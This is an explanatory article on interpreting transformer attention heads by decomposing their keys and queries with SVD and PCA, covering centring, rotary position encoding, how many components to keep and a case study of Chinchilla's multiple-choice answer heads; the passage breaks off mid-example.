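# Explaining attention heads with singular value decomposition of keys and queries, and the limits of low-dimensional plots of hidden states

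## Keys, queries and the idea of reducing them to a few directions

Today's large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer's attention heads carry information from one token to another. For each token, a head divides a fixed amount of attention among that token and the ones before it, and copies the most information from the tokens that get the most attention. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow, want to know why a head attends to one token rather than another.

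The attention score determines how large each share is, but it is a single number. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the score does not show how the two tokens interact. A verb and an earlier noun might have the same high score because of grammar, topic, position or some mixture of these.

Researchers often try to explain an attention score by studying the key and query vectors that produce it. They collect these vectors over many inputs, find the few directions along which they vary most, plot the vectors along those directions, and use the plot to infer what the head is matching. This assumes that the directions with the most variance are the ones the head relies on.

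### How a head computes its scores

At every layer a transformer holds one vector for each token, the token's *hidden state*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put its size at hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A head works in a much smaller space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. Three learned matrices take the hidden state $x_i$ of token $i$ into that space and produce a *query*, a *key* and a *value*:

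$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

The *attention score* of token $i$ for an earlier token $j$ is the dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head adds up the values in those proportions. With $d_h$ for the number of dimensions in the head,

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j,$$

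where a fourth matrix, $W_O$, carries the result back to the size of a hidden state. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, modest differences between them become large differences in attention.

Suppose a head has $d_h = 2$. The first coordinate of each key is 3 for nouns and −3 for other words, and the second is 1 for plurals and −1 for singulars. A later token has the query (1, 1) and can attend to only four tokens.

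| Earlier token | Key | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (3, 1) | 4 | 0.79 |
| house | (3, −1) | 2 | 0.19 |
| these | (−3, 1) | −2 | 0.01 |
| a | (−3, −1) | −4 | 0.003 |

Most of the attention goes to the plural noun. The score of 4 for "dogs" comes from 3 for being a noun and 1 for being plural, but a key of (1, 3) would also have scored 4, mostly for being plural. In a real head, nobody assigns meanings to the coordinates, and there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to have one. Rotating all the queries and keys together leaves every dot product unchanged, so the axes in which a model stores them are arbitrary. If the vectors contain something interpretable, it is more likely to lie along a direction that combines several stored coordinates.

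Keys and queries determine only where a head attends. The values and $W_O$ determine what it copies from there, and Elhage and colleagues stress that the two operations are completely separable. For example, a head that attends to plural nouns could be copying their number, their meaning, or something else about them. Explaining the keys and queries therefore explains only half of the head, though it is usually the half people mean when they ask why the model attended to a particular word.

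### Finding a head and explaining it

A large model has thousands of heads, so researchers need a reason to choose one before plotting its keys. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) divide the work into circuit identification, which finds the components involved in a behaviour, and explaining what each component computes. They note that several automated methods exist for finding components, but relatively little work has gone into explaining them.

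In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how much each component of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model with 80 layers of 64 heads, contributed directly to the correct answer letter on multiple-choice questions. Forty-five components, 32 of them attention heads, accounted for 80% of the summed positive contribution. They also replaced a component's output with its output from a different prompt and observed how the answer changed. This is an *intervention*, which means changing part of a model's internal vectors during a run and measuring the effect downstream.

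A list of 32 heads is a real finding, but it does not show what any of them responds to, so it gives little help in predicting how they will respond to a new kind of prompt. Lieberum and colleagues make this complaint about earlier work, which more often established how information flows between components than what the information is. *Beyond Components* (2025) likewise observes that circuit studies have typically treated a head as an indivisible unit, and it reports separate directions with separate functions within one head. Reducing keys and queries to a few directions is part of this effort to explain a head that someone has already found.

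### Singular value decomposition

Suppose a researcher has run a model on many inputs and stored $n$ vectors from one head, each with $d$ coordinates, as the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $X$. Singular value decomposition (SVD) factorises that matrix, as it can any matrix, into three:

$$X = U \Sigma V^\top.$$

The columns of $V$ are $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, called *components*. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds a non-negative *singular value* $\sigma_i$ for each component, in decreasing order. A larger value means the data extend further along that component. Each row of $U\Sigma$ gives the position of one stored vector along the components, and a two-dimensional plot of keys or queries usually shows two columns of this matrix.

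Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, describes a procedure that arrives at the same directions and is easier to picture. It first finds the direction along which the data vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest variance at right angles to those already found, and repeats this step until there are as many directions as dimensions. His example is a ball on a spring, filmed by three cameras at arbitrary angles. Each camera records two coordinates, so every frame yields six numbers, although the ball only moves back and forth along a line. The procedure recovers that line as the top component, and the other five directions contain little besides camera jitter.

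Principal component analysis (PCA) is the same operation with one step before it. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, a review of the method, show that PCA is equivalent to an SVD of the data after subtracting the mean of each column. The variance along component $i$ is then $\sigma_i^2/(n-1)$, and the *explained variance* of the top $k$ components is their share of the total:

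$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_d^2}.$$

If the average is not subtracted, the ratio measures squared distance from the origin instead of spread around the average, and a large average can largely determine the first component. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% as a common, if subjective, threshold for how much variance to keep. People who want a plot often keep two or three components regardless of the percentage.

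The review also gives a good example of interpreting components. Two components account for 78.8% and 16.7% of the variance in nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first is a weighted average of all nine measurements, so it describes the size of the tooth. The second contrasts length with height and width, so it describes shape. On the plot, the teeth form a compact group, which researchers think is one species, and a broader group, which they assign to a related animal. The groups differ mainly in shape, even though that component has only about a fifth as much variance as size. Keeping only the first component would have preserved nearly four fifths of the variance but probably hidden the second animal.

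### What the best approximation is best at

Keeping the top $k$ components means replacing each vector by the part of it that lies within them. If $V_k$ holds the first $k$ columns of $V$, the *rank-k projection* of a vector $x$ is

$$\hat{x} = V_k V_k^\top x.$$

The result still has $d$ coordinates, so a model can go on using it in place of the original, but it can vary in only $k$ directions. The Eckart–Young theorem gives this projection its special standing. Of all the ways to approximate $X$ by a matrix of rank $k$ or less, the one built from the top $k$ components has the smallest total squared error,

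$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert x_j - \hat{x}_j \rVert^2 = \sigma_{k+1}^2 + \dots + \sigma_d^2.$$

The guarantee is strong and holds for any data, but it covers only the distance between the stored vectors and their replacements. It does not cover attention scores, softmax or the model's next word.

In the invented head, for example, the four keys already average to zero, and their components are the two coordinate axes, with singular values 6 and 2. The noun axis therefore explains 36/40, or 90%, of the variance. Projecting onto it moves each key by 1, for a total squared error of 4, the lowest possible with a single direction. But the projected keys of "dogs" and "house" are now both (3, 0), so each gets a score of 3 and an attention weight of 0.49. In the original head, "dogs" had a weight of 0.79 and "house" 0.19. Someone looking at the one-dimensional plot would conclude that the head attends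 to nouns, but would miss its preference for plurals.

If the later token's query had been (1, 0), the same projection would have left every attention weight unchanged. The keys, the components and the 90% are the same in both cases, so the explained variance of the keys cannot distinguish them. Friedman and colleagues decompose keys and queries together, stacked in one matrix, which at least lets the queries influence the choice of directions. But SVD still minimises squared distance between vectors, and an error that is small by that measure may not be small in the scores.

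### The inference from variance to explanation

Written out, the reasoning behind the practice goes roughly like this:

1. The top few components of a head's keys and queries keep most of their variance.
2. Whatever keeps most of the variance keeps what the head uses to direct its attention.
3. So an account of what those components encode is an account of what the head does.

We can use the singular values to calculate how much variance the components keep, but the result depends on the sample of inputs. Jolliffe and Cadima emphasise that the dataset at hand defines the components, and they describe the main uses of PCA as descriptive rather than inferential. A claim about how a head works needs more support than a description of the vectors collected from it.

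The case for reducing keys and queries to a few directions rests mostly on the assumption that the head uses the directions with the most variance. Shlens lists the belief that large variances have important structure among the assumptions of PCA, and calls it "a strong, and sometimes, incorrect assumption". There is a decent argument for it in the example of the ball on the spring, where the motion is large and the camera noise is small, so anything small is probably noise. That argument does not apply directly to a neural network, because keys and queries are computed and contain no camera noise. A direction with little variance may be an unused leftover of training or a distinction that the head needs only occasionally, and we can't tell which from the variance alone.

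The inference still has some basis. A feature that a head uses constantly must produce some variation in its keys and queries, and it would be surprising if the strongest directions were unrelated to what the head does. Researchers still reason this way, from weights as well as from collected vectors. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (September 2026) applies SVD to the product of a head's query and key weight matrices and takes the top singular vectors as descriptors of the head's behaviour. This ranks directions by how strongly the weights amplify them, regardless of the data, so the inference rests on a premise about amplification instead of variance.

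### Faithfulness, and on which inputs

We can test the inference by replacing the head's keys and queries with their rank-k projections and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This gives a *simplified model* whose attention and predictions we can compare with the original's. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a simplified model, or an explanation, matches what the original model computes and predicts. It differs from accuracy because a faithful simplified model repeats the original's mistakes, and correcting one would make it less faithful.

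Whether a simplification is faithful also depends on the inputs. *In-distribution* inputs resemble those used to train the model or fit the simplification, while *out-of-distribution* inputs differ from them systematically. If a model was trained on brackets nested at most ten deep, a new sequence nested six deep is in-distribution and one nested fifteen deep is not. An input can also be in-distribution for the model but out-of-distribution for its simplification. Chinchilla was trained on a broad range of text, but Lieberum and colleagues fitted their components on multiple-choice questions labelled A to D, so the components may not describe how the model handles a question labelled with random letters, even if the model answers it correctly.

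Unfamiliar inputs matter even if they are few. A researcher can run the model to see how it behaves on familiar inputs, but Friedman and colleagues want an explanation partly to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, including failures and possibly unsafe behaviour. A high explained variance on a sample of familiar inputs does not show that an explanation can do this. When they ran small models with projected keys and queries, the results matched the original models closely on familiar inputs but less closely on several kinds of new ones.

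## Collecting the vectors and computing the decomposition

Reducing a head's keys and queries to a few directions takes two runs of the model. The first collects the vectors, and the second shows how the head behaves with the reduced versions. For a single head, the steps are:

1. Choose a set of prompts, and the token positions to study within them.
2. Run the model and record the head's keys and queries at those positions.
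3. Stack them as the rows of one matrix.
4. Compute the SVD of that matrix.
5. Keep the top $k$ components as the columns of $V_k$.
6. Project each key onto them, which gives $V_k V_k^\top k_j$.
7. Recompute each score as $q_i \cdot (V_k V_k^\top k_j)$ and let the model continue from there.

```
# One head with d dimensions. Shapes are on the right.
K = record_keys(prompts, positions)         # (n_keys, d)
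Q = record_queries(prompts, positions)      # (n_queries, d)

Z = stack_rows(K, Q)                        # (n_keys + n_queries, d)
U, S, Vt = svd(Z)                           # Vt: (d, d)
V_k = transpose(Vt[:k])                     # (d, k)

# The simplified head on a sequence of T tokens
K_hat = K_seq @ V_k @ transpose(V_k)        # (T, d)
scores = Q_seq @ transpose(K_hat)           # (T, T)
weights = softmax(mask(scores) / sqrt(d))   # (T, T), rows sum to 1
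```

The last step doesn't project the query, but doing so would give the same score. Projecting a vector a second time has no further effect, so the dot product of a query with a projected key equals the dot product of the two projections, as Lesens, Rakhshan and Rabusseau note in *KQ-SVD* (2025). Their aim is to save memory. A model that generates text stores the keys of all earlier tokens, and engineers use this decomposition to store them in fewer dimensions. Much of the evidence on the choices below comes from researchers with this aim, who measure how well reduced keys reproduce attention and have little interest in what the directions mean.

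### Prompts and positions

Friedman and colleagues collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences. Lesens and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, giving 262,144 keys per head. Both samples contain far more vectors than a head has dimensions, so the kind of text sampled probably matters more than the amount.

Recording the vectors at every position captures what the head does across the whole text, but gives the most weight to whatever is most common there. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), whose tool *AttentionViz* plots the keys and queries of every head in a model, suggest trying other sampling methods to reduce the bias towards frequent words.

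Whether to include the first token in the decomposition is a separate decision. Many heads put most of their attention on it when there is nothing useful to retrieve. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the models it studied, the first token's key lies unusually close to the origin, while the other keys form a tight cluster some distance away. In a sample of 20-token sentences, first tokens make up 5% of the rows. If their squared distance from the average key is 100 and that of a typical key is 1, they contribute about five times as much variance as all the other keys combined. The top component would then mostly separate first tokens from the rest, which is a real property of the head but doesn't explain how it distributes attention among the other tokens.

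The alternative is to record only the positions that matter for a task. Lieberum and colleagues ran 1,024 multiple-choice prompts and kept the keys at the four answer labels and the query at the final token, to learn how a head distinguishes one label from another. The components they found cannot show why the head attends to labels instead of other words, since the sample contains no keys from other words. When they tested the reduced vectors, they substituted them only at the same positions, which was the right precaution because a projection fitted to four labels may badly distort the key of an ordinary noun.

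### Centring and the four parts of a score

Whether to subtract the average before the SVD sounds like a technicality, but it affects which directions come out on top, and for queries it can remove part of what the head does. Let $\mu_q$ and $\mu_k$ be the average query and the average key in the sample, and write each vector as its average plus a deviation:

$$q_i = \mu_q + \delta q_i, \qquad k_j = \mu_k + \delta k_j.$$

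Multiplying out the dot product gives four terms:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \mu_q \cdot \mu_k + \delta q_i \cdot \mu_k + \mu_q \cdot \delta k_j + \delta q_i \cdot \delta k_j.$$

The first two terms do not depend on which key the query meets. Together they equal $q_i \cdot \mu_k$, which raises or lowers all the scores of a query by the same amount. Softmax ignores such a shift. If $s_j$ is the score for key $j$ and $c$ is any constant,

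$$\frac{\exp(s_j - c)}{\sum_m \exp(s_m - c)} = \frac{e^{-c}\exp(s_j)}{e^{-c}\sum_m \exp(s_m)} = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_m \exp(s_m)}.$$

Subtracting the mean key from every key therefore changes no attention weight. *SageAttention* (2024) uses this to round keys to 8-bit numbers with less error, and Yeh and colleagues use it to move the keys closer to the queries in a plot. The subtracted vector can be the average over one prompt, the average over a whole dataset, or any other vector, as long as it is the same for every key a query can attend to. Subtracting the labels' mean key from the label keys alone would change how much attention the labels get relative to other words.

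The third term, $\mu_q \cdot \delta k_j$, differs from key to key but is the same for all queries, so it measures how much the head favours a key in general. Subtracting the mean query from every query removes this term, which can change the attention weights. *Kernel-based Interpolatory Methods for Context Compression of Attention Mechanisms* (2026) mentions in passing a quick argument that shifting queries cannot be harmless. A shift can turn any query into any other, so if shifts made no difference, attention would not depend on the query.

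In the invented head from the previous section, the query (1, 1) matched plural nouns. Suppose the average query in the sample is (1, 0), so that the head attends to nouns on average and only some queries give extra weight to plurals.

| Earlier token | Original weight | After adding (5, 5) to every key | After subtracting the mean query |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| house | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
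| these | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| a | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

With the mean query subtracted, the head seems to attend to plurals of any kind. The component that favoured nouns was common to every query, so centring removed it.

An experiment on images suggests that the third and fourth terms can have quite different effects. In *Disentangled Non-Local Neural Networks*, Yin, Yao and colleagues (2020) trained attention layers that used only one of the two terms to label every pixel of a street scene. With only the fourth term, attention mostly stayed within regions of the same category, with an overlap of 0.635 against 0.259 for a random map. With only the third, it went to the boundaries between regions (0.460 against 0.135). A standard layer, which adds the two terms before softmax, showed both patterns much more weakly. The experiment does not show how often the terms differ this way in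 language models, but it is a good reason to look at the third term before discarding it.

For a given set of components, centring the keys makes no difference to the simplified head, because $q_i \cdot V_k V_k^\top \mu_k$ is again the same for every key. It only affects which components the SVD returns. Wertheimer and colleagues found that in Llama 3, a single direction accounts for over 75% of the squared distance of a head's keys or queries from the origin, on average. The vectors form a tight cluster far from the origin, so that direction mostly points towards their average. In a head where the mean key cancels, the strongest component of an uncentred SVD of the keys would therefore mostly capture the mean key, which has no effect on attention.

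The keys and queries also need to be centered separately, by subtracting the average key from the keys and the average query from the queries. A standard PCA routine applied to the stacked matrix subtracts one average from all the rows. If the keys and queries form two distant clusters, as they do in Llama 3, this leaves the gap between them unchanged, and the top component may do little more than separate keys from queries.

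A sensible default is to subtract each set's own mean before stacking, then compute the scores with the original, uncentred queries. This keeps the part of the third term that lies within the chosen components. The SVD may still choose the wrong components, because centring removes the mean query from its input. A direction in which the keys barely vary could still affect the scores a lot if the mean query is long in that direction. Comparing the third term before and after the projection would reveal this. Lieberum and colleagues centred both sets for the Chinchilla heads after checking that only the fourth term held significant information about the correct label.

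### Keys and queries together or separately

Decomposing the keys and queries together gives them the same axes, so a researcher can plot both in one picture and look for queries that lie near the keys they attend to. Distance is only an approximate guide to attention, which depends on dot products, but it often works fairly well. After Yeh and colleagues aligned and rescaled the two sets, the average rank correlation between cosine distance and dot product was −0.94 for the heads of the language model BERT and −0.79 for those of GPT-2.

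Separate decompositions show what varies most among the keys and what varies most among the queries, which may be all a researcher wants to know, but using them to simplify the head is risky. The invented head's keys vary most along the noun axis. If its queries varied most along the plural axis, keeping one component of each would make the projected keys and queries perpendicular. Every score would be zero and the head would spread its attention evenly, even though each projection was the best one-component approximation of its own set.

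Lesens and colleagues compared the options on four Llama and Mistral models, fitting each projection on one set of passages and evaluating it on another. An SVD of the keys alone reproduced the keys best, as it must, but did poorly on the queries and therefore on the scores. Stacking the keys and queries reproduced the queries better. A third method, which fits the products of keys and queries directly, was about as accurate as stacking on the keys and queries themselves and more accurate on the scores, because the first two methods ignore which keys are multiplied by which queries. *AttSVD* (2026) says that an SVD of raw keys wastes rank "on directions attention never queries", and it weights the keys by the directions of the queries before decomposing them. In an explanation, unqueried directions do more harm than wasting rank, because someone may interpret them.

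Stacking also has a weakness, because its result depends on how large the keys are relative to the queries. Multiplying all the keys by 10 and dividing all the queries by 10 leaves every score unchanged, but it makes the keys' share of the variance 10,000 times larger relative to the queries'. The SVD's directions then depend almost entirely on the keys. Lesens and colleagues prove that as the queries become small relative to the keys, the error of the joint method approaches that of the keys-only method. When they rescaled Llama 2's keys and queries this way, the two errors were nearly indistinguishable.

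Queries and keys in a trained model can differ in average length even if nobody has rescaled them. Yeh and colleagues found that in GPT-2 the average query was shorter than the average key by 4.59, while in BERT the difference was only 0.41, and the experts they consulted could not explain it. They correct for this by multiplying the queries by a constant and dividing the keys by the same constant, which they choose so that nearby pairs in the plot tend to have high dot products. A simpler correction is to give both sets the same total squared length before stacking them. Neither correction changes attention, but either can reorder the components, so the ranking depends partly on an arbitrary scale.

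The number of rows acts as a weight in the same way. With four labels and one final token per prompt, Lieberum and colleagues had four keys for every query. In many recent models, several query heads share one set of keys, so stacking the queries of the whole group gives the queries more weight. Someone who wants to explain one of those heads should probably stack the keys with only that head's queries.

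### Before or after rotary position encoding

The score formula so far has no place for word order. The bracket models that Friedman and colleagues trained add a learned position vector to each token's hidden state, so the recorded keys and queries already contain whatever the head knows about position. Most current language models instead use *rotary position encoding* (RoPE), which acts on the keys and queries themselves. It divides the coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the score becomes

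$$(R_i q_i) \cdot (R_j k_j) = q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j,$$

so it depends on the two vectors and on the distance between the tokens. A researcher can record the vectors before the rotation or after it.

The argument for recording keys and queries before the position-dependent rotation is that the same word then has a similar key wherever it occurs. *KV-COBRA* (2026) explains that the rotation turns the same cloud of keys differently at each position, so a single set of directions has to fit the average of all the rotated copies, which is much closer to a round ball. *Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches* (2026) reports that, at the same storage, the error of compressed keys in Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-13B was 41% to 64% higher after the rotation than before it. Some structure still remains after the rotation, as *FDC* (2024) reports many small singular values in a joint decomposition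 of rotated keys and queries.

The argument against using unrotated vectors is that their dot products are not the scores the head uses. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) examines heads in which tokens attend to others a fixed distance back. In these heads, the unrotated keys or queries are almost the same for every token, so a plot of them would show a single cluster. Because $q$ and $k$ are nearly constant, $q^\top R_{j-i}\, k$ depends almost entirely on distance, and the rotation produces nearly the whole pattern.

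Unrotated vectors are therefore the better choice for studying how a head responds to content, provided that the test uses the real scores. The simplified model should project the keys first, then rotate them as the original model does, and only then take the dot products. Two of the conveniences described above no longer hold in this case:

- Projecting the query as well as the key can change the score, because a rotation now comes between the two projections.
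- The mean key no longer cancels. Its contribution to a score is $q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, \mu_k$, which varies with distance. *SAKI-RoPE* (2026), which centres keys before compressing them, adds the mean back before rotating.

Subtracting the mean of the *rotated* keys is still harmless. Decomposing the weight matrices instead of the collected vectors does not avoid the problem, because with rotary encoding the SVD of the weights only approximates the interaction (*SVD-Attention*, 2026).

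### How many components to keep

The oldest way to choose $k$ is to plot the variance of each component in order and look for a bend, after which further components add little. Lieberum and colleagues saw a bend at three components in every head they studied, and those three components together explained between 65% and 80% of the variance of the keys and queries. A clear bend is decent evidence that a few directions stand out from the rest. However, many curves fall smoothly, and then different people may choose different values of $k$ from the same plot.

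A fixed threshold removes that judgement. Lesens and colleagues keep the smallest number of components that discards at most 10% of the squared singular values. *SALS* (2025) counts components in the same way to compare keys before and after rotary encoding, and finds that the rotated keys need more. The number is easy to reproduce, but it depends on how the data are prepared. If one direction in the uncentred data holds 75% of the total, a 90% threshold requires only 60% of what remains, whereas the same threshold is much stricter after centring.

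The third rule is to try increasing values of $k$ until the simplified model behaves like the original. Friedman and colleagues measure how far the two models' attention patterns diverge and how often their final predictions agree. In one of their bracket models, which has 32-dimensional keys and queries, four components were enough for nearly 100% agreement on sequences with familiar bracket structures.

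This rule checks whether the discarded part of the vectors made any difference to behaviour on the inputs tested, while the other two use the variance curve, which shows only how closely the reduced vectors match the originals. A variance threshold can therefore keep too few components to preserve the behaviour, or more than it needs. For the invented head, one component would have met a 90% threshold, but keeping only that component lost the head's preference for plurals. In Chinchilla, a 90% threshold would have required more than three components, but three were enough to reproduce the heads' effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

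The behavioural rule seems clearly better because the goal is to explain what the head does, but it can mislead. Agreement on the final prediction is a coarse measure, because a model that gives its answer a high probability may still predict it after its attention has shifted a good deal. Comparing the attention weights as well catches some of these cases. The result also depends on leaving the rest of the model intact. Friedman and colleagues simplified one head at a time, and they warn that simplifying a whole circuit might have more dramatic effects. Finally, if the head needs a fifth direction only for deeply nested brackets, someone who tests it only on shallow ones will keep four.

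### Clustering as the discrete alternative

Clustering restricts the vectors to a short list of values, whereas a projection allows any combination of a few directions. The usual method, *k-means*, starts with $k$ centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. (Here $k$ is the number of clusters, not the number of components.) Friedman and colleagues cluster the keys and queries separately, then build the simplified model by replacing each key and query with its nearest centre before computing the attention.

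Clustering is attractive because it turns the head into a lookup table. Friedman and colleagues use 16 clusters of queries and 16 of keys for their plots, which gives only 256 possible scores, and a researcher can examine each cluster's members to see what they have in common. The explanation then consists of cases ("queries of this kind attend to keys of that kind") instead of directions that someone has to name. Friedman and colleagues point to a long line of earlier work that extracted discrete rules from recurrent neural networks in this way.

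Clustering keys and queries separately causes less trouble than projecting them separately, because the cluster centres remain full vectors in the head's original space and their dot products are still meaningful. The lookup table should contain those dot products. Pairing each query cluster with the nearest key cluster, as Friedman and colleagues do in their plots, makes the result easier to read, but the nearest key does not always have the highest score.

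The drawback of clustering is that all the keys in a cluster get the same score from a given query. If a head gives the most attention to the most recent of several similar tokens, and the clusters group those tokens together, that pattern is lost. Like SVD, k-means minimises squared distance, so it has the same bias towards large differences. With two clusters, the invented head's keys divide into nouns and other words, and "dogs" and "house" again get equal attention. Four clusters would reproduce these four keys exactly, but a real head has thousands of distinct keys, and a table with enough clusters to preserve them all would be too large to read.

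## Reading the components: multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

The Chinchilla study covers the whole procedure, from choosing heads to testing what their components mean. Lieberum and colleagues published it in 2023, when most work of this kind used much smaller models, such as the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They wanted to find out whether the same techniques would work at 70 billion parameters.

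Lieberum and colleagues used questions from MMLU, a benchmark of roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high-school biology to professional accounting. Each prompt had a one-line preamble about a knowledgeable AI, then a question, four options labelled (A) to (D), and the words "Answer: (". To answer correctly, a model has to work out which option is right and then produce its letter. They examined only the second step, which was surprisingly hard for models of that generation. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla picked the right letter 26% of the time, which is about chance, but did slightly better (32%) when they scored the text of the answers instead. The 70-billion-parameter model picked the right letter 68% of the time.

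Much smaller models can now do this step. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports that a Qwen model with half a billion parameters gets a perfect score on four-option questions whose answers appear in the prompt.

### The correct letter heads

The 32 heads that contributed most directly to the right answer fell into rough groups. Some attended mostly to one fixed letter, whichever answer was right. Some spread their attention evenly over the four labels, and others attended to the last few tokens of the prompt. The most interesting were the *correct letter heads*, which attended from the final token to the label of the right answer and raised the probability of that letter. One of them, head 62 in layer 40, had the largest direct contribution of any part of the model.

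These heads attend to the answer's label, not its text. In a model like Chinchilla, a token receives information only from the tokens before it, and the label "B" comes before the text of option B. The hidden state at "B" therefore can't encode whether option B is right. Some earlier part of the model has to identify the right answer and pass that information to the final token, where it can affect the query.

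Lieberum and colleagues found likely candidates, which they call *content gatherers*, that attend from the final token to the last words of the right answer. Changing the output of one of them, head 18 in layer 24, had the most consistent effect on where the correct letter heads attended. On this account, the correct letter heads' queries encode which option is right, their keys distinguish the four labels, and their values contain the letters to copy. Lieberum and colleagues describe their analysis of the content gatherers as preliminary.

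The argument has a loophole. The label "C" comes after options A and B, so its key could encode whether one of them was right, and a head might then find the answer from the keys alone. To check, Lieberum and colleagues wrote each key and query as an average plus a deviation, which splits each attention score into four terms. If the keys alone marked the right answer, the average query would favour the right label. Over 1,024 prompts, with each letter correct in a quarter of them, only the product of the two deviations identified the right label. They suspect that the average query instead separates labels from all other tokens.

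A forum post on Llama 3 models, *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, supports the same conclusion with a different test. Some of its prompts put the question after the options, so the model processed every option before reaching the question. In that format, nothing stored at an option can mark it as correct. Yet the heads with the largest direct contributions were nearly the same as in ordinary prompts. This held for three combinations of model and question type, using models with 3 and 70 billion parameters. As the author acknowledges, a list of heads is an incomplete picture of a mechanism, and the same heads might use different information in the two formats.

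### Three components and a tetrahedron

The variance curve of every correct letter head bends at three components. Lieberum and colleagues tested whether those three were enough to direct the heads' attention. They took two prompts with independently chosen questions and computed a head's attention on the second prompt from keys and queries projected onto the three components. They inserted that attention at the final token while the model ran on the first prompt, and measured how much probability the model gave to the second prompt's answer. The effect was the same as with attention computed from the full keys and queries, so the 20% to 35% of the variance that the projection removed was unnecessary on these prompts.

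In the plot for head 62 of layer 40, the keys form four tight clusters, one for each label, at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries for prompts whose answer is B point in the same direction as the keys at "B", and the same holds for the other letters, but the queries are much less cleanly separated than the keys. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that the keys are the same whichever answer is right, while the spread of the queries reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer. But when they compared the average keys and queries of all the correct letter heads, at least two letters overlapped significantly in every head.

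From the plot they guessed that the components encode the position of an item in a list, so that "B" has the key for "second item" and the query asks for the second item. The guess is reasonable, but the shape of the plot gives it little support. Each prompt supplies one key per label, so the four clusters are equally large, and after centring their averages must add up to zero:

$$\bar{k}_A + \bar{k}_B + \bar{k}_C + \bar{k}_D = 0.$$

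Any three of these averages determine the fourth, so they span at most three dimensions. Any head whose keys form a separate, tight cluster for each of four labels would therefore produce a bend at three components or earlier. If the clusters are about equally far from each other, they form a tetrahedron. Keys that encoded only the identity of the letter, and nothing about a list, could give exactly the same plot.

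Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied heads that choose between options in four newer model families. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, they note that keys at the labels can be strongly structured simply because the four letters are different tokens. These heads mostly attend to the line breaks that end the options, so they resemble the content gatherers more than the correct letter heads. A plot of only their label keys might therefore show neat clusters at tokens the heads barely attend to.

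### Changing the labels

In an ordinary prompt, "B" is always the second item, and SVD can't separate letter from position when the two always vary together in its sample. To separate them, Lieberum and colleagues changed the prompts, collected new keys and queries, projected these onto the components they had already found, and repeated the patching experiment. When the options are O, E, B and P, the components should still direct attention to the right label if they encode position in a list, but should fail if they encode the letters A to D.

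Some of the changes didn't involve the labels. Replacing the line breaks between options with periods or semicolons made no significant difference, and neither did removing the preamble, so the components don't depend on the exact layout of the question.

When the answers were labelled with random capital letters, the simplified heads recovered between a third and a half of the loss, which is higher when the model gives the right letter less probability. This is more than we would expect if the components encoded only the letters A to D, but less than if they encoded a general position in a list. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the components encode some information that generalises to other letters and some that is specific to A to D.

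The test with digits is harder to interpret. The prompt needed a different format because Chinchilla would otherwise have read "(1)" as a single token, and even then the full model did poorly. The correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. In a closer but informal look, the values at the digits appeared intact while the attention to them was near zero, so the failure was probably in the keys and queries. This result provides little evidence about whether three components are a good approximation, because the complete heads weren't working either. But it is evidence against describing these heads as a mechanism for enumerated lists in general.

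Lieberum and colleagues also considered whether the components might encode absolute position in the text, such as "token 110". They partly ruled this out with the original patching experiment. The two prompts usually had different lengths, so their labels were at different positions, but attention computed from one prompt still worked in the other.

This kind of test is easy to run and can be much more informative than adding prompts like the ones already in the sample. Another thousand questions labelled A to D would have made the four clusters denser but would not have helped to choose between the two interpretations. Researchers still choose the alterations based on the alternatives they think of, and here there were only a few.

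### What the lengths and angles added

The loss shows that the components work less well with random letters, but not how the vectors have changed. Lieberum and colleagues therefore compared the keys and queries from each altered prompt with the average keys from ordinary prompts, using the average key at "B" for the second option, for example. They measured the angle between each new vector and the average key, which shows whether the two point the same way, and the length of the new vector's projection onto that key, which shows how far it extends in that direction.

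The keys and queries pointed in roughly the same directions as the original clusters. The keys usually had a very high cosine similarity to them, and most of the queries were above 0.6, where 1 means the same direction. The vectors were shorter for random letters and shorter still for digits, so they lay closer to the average key or query.

Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a query points straight at one corner of a regular tetrahedron. The right label might then have a score of 3, after the usual division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, and the other three labels −1 each. If no other tokens compete, softmax gives the right label this much attention:

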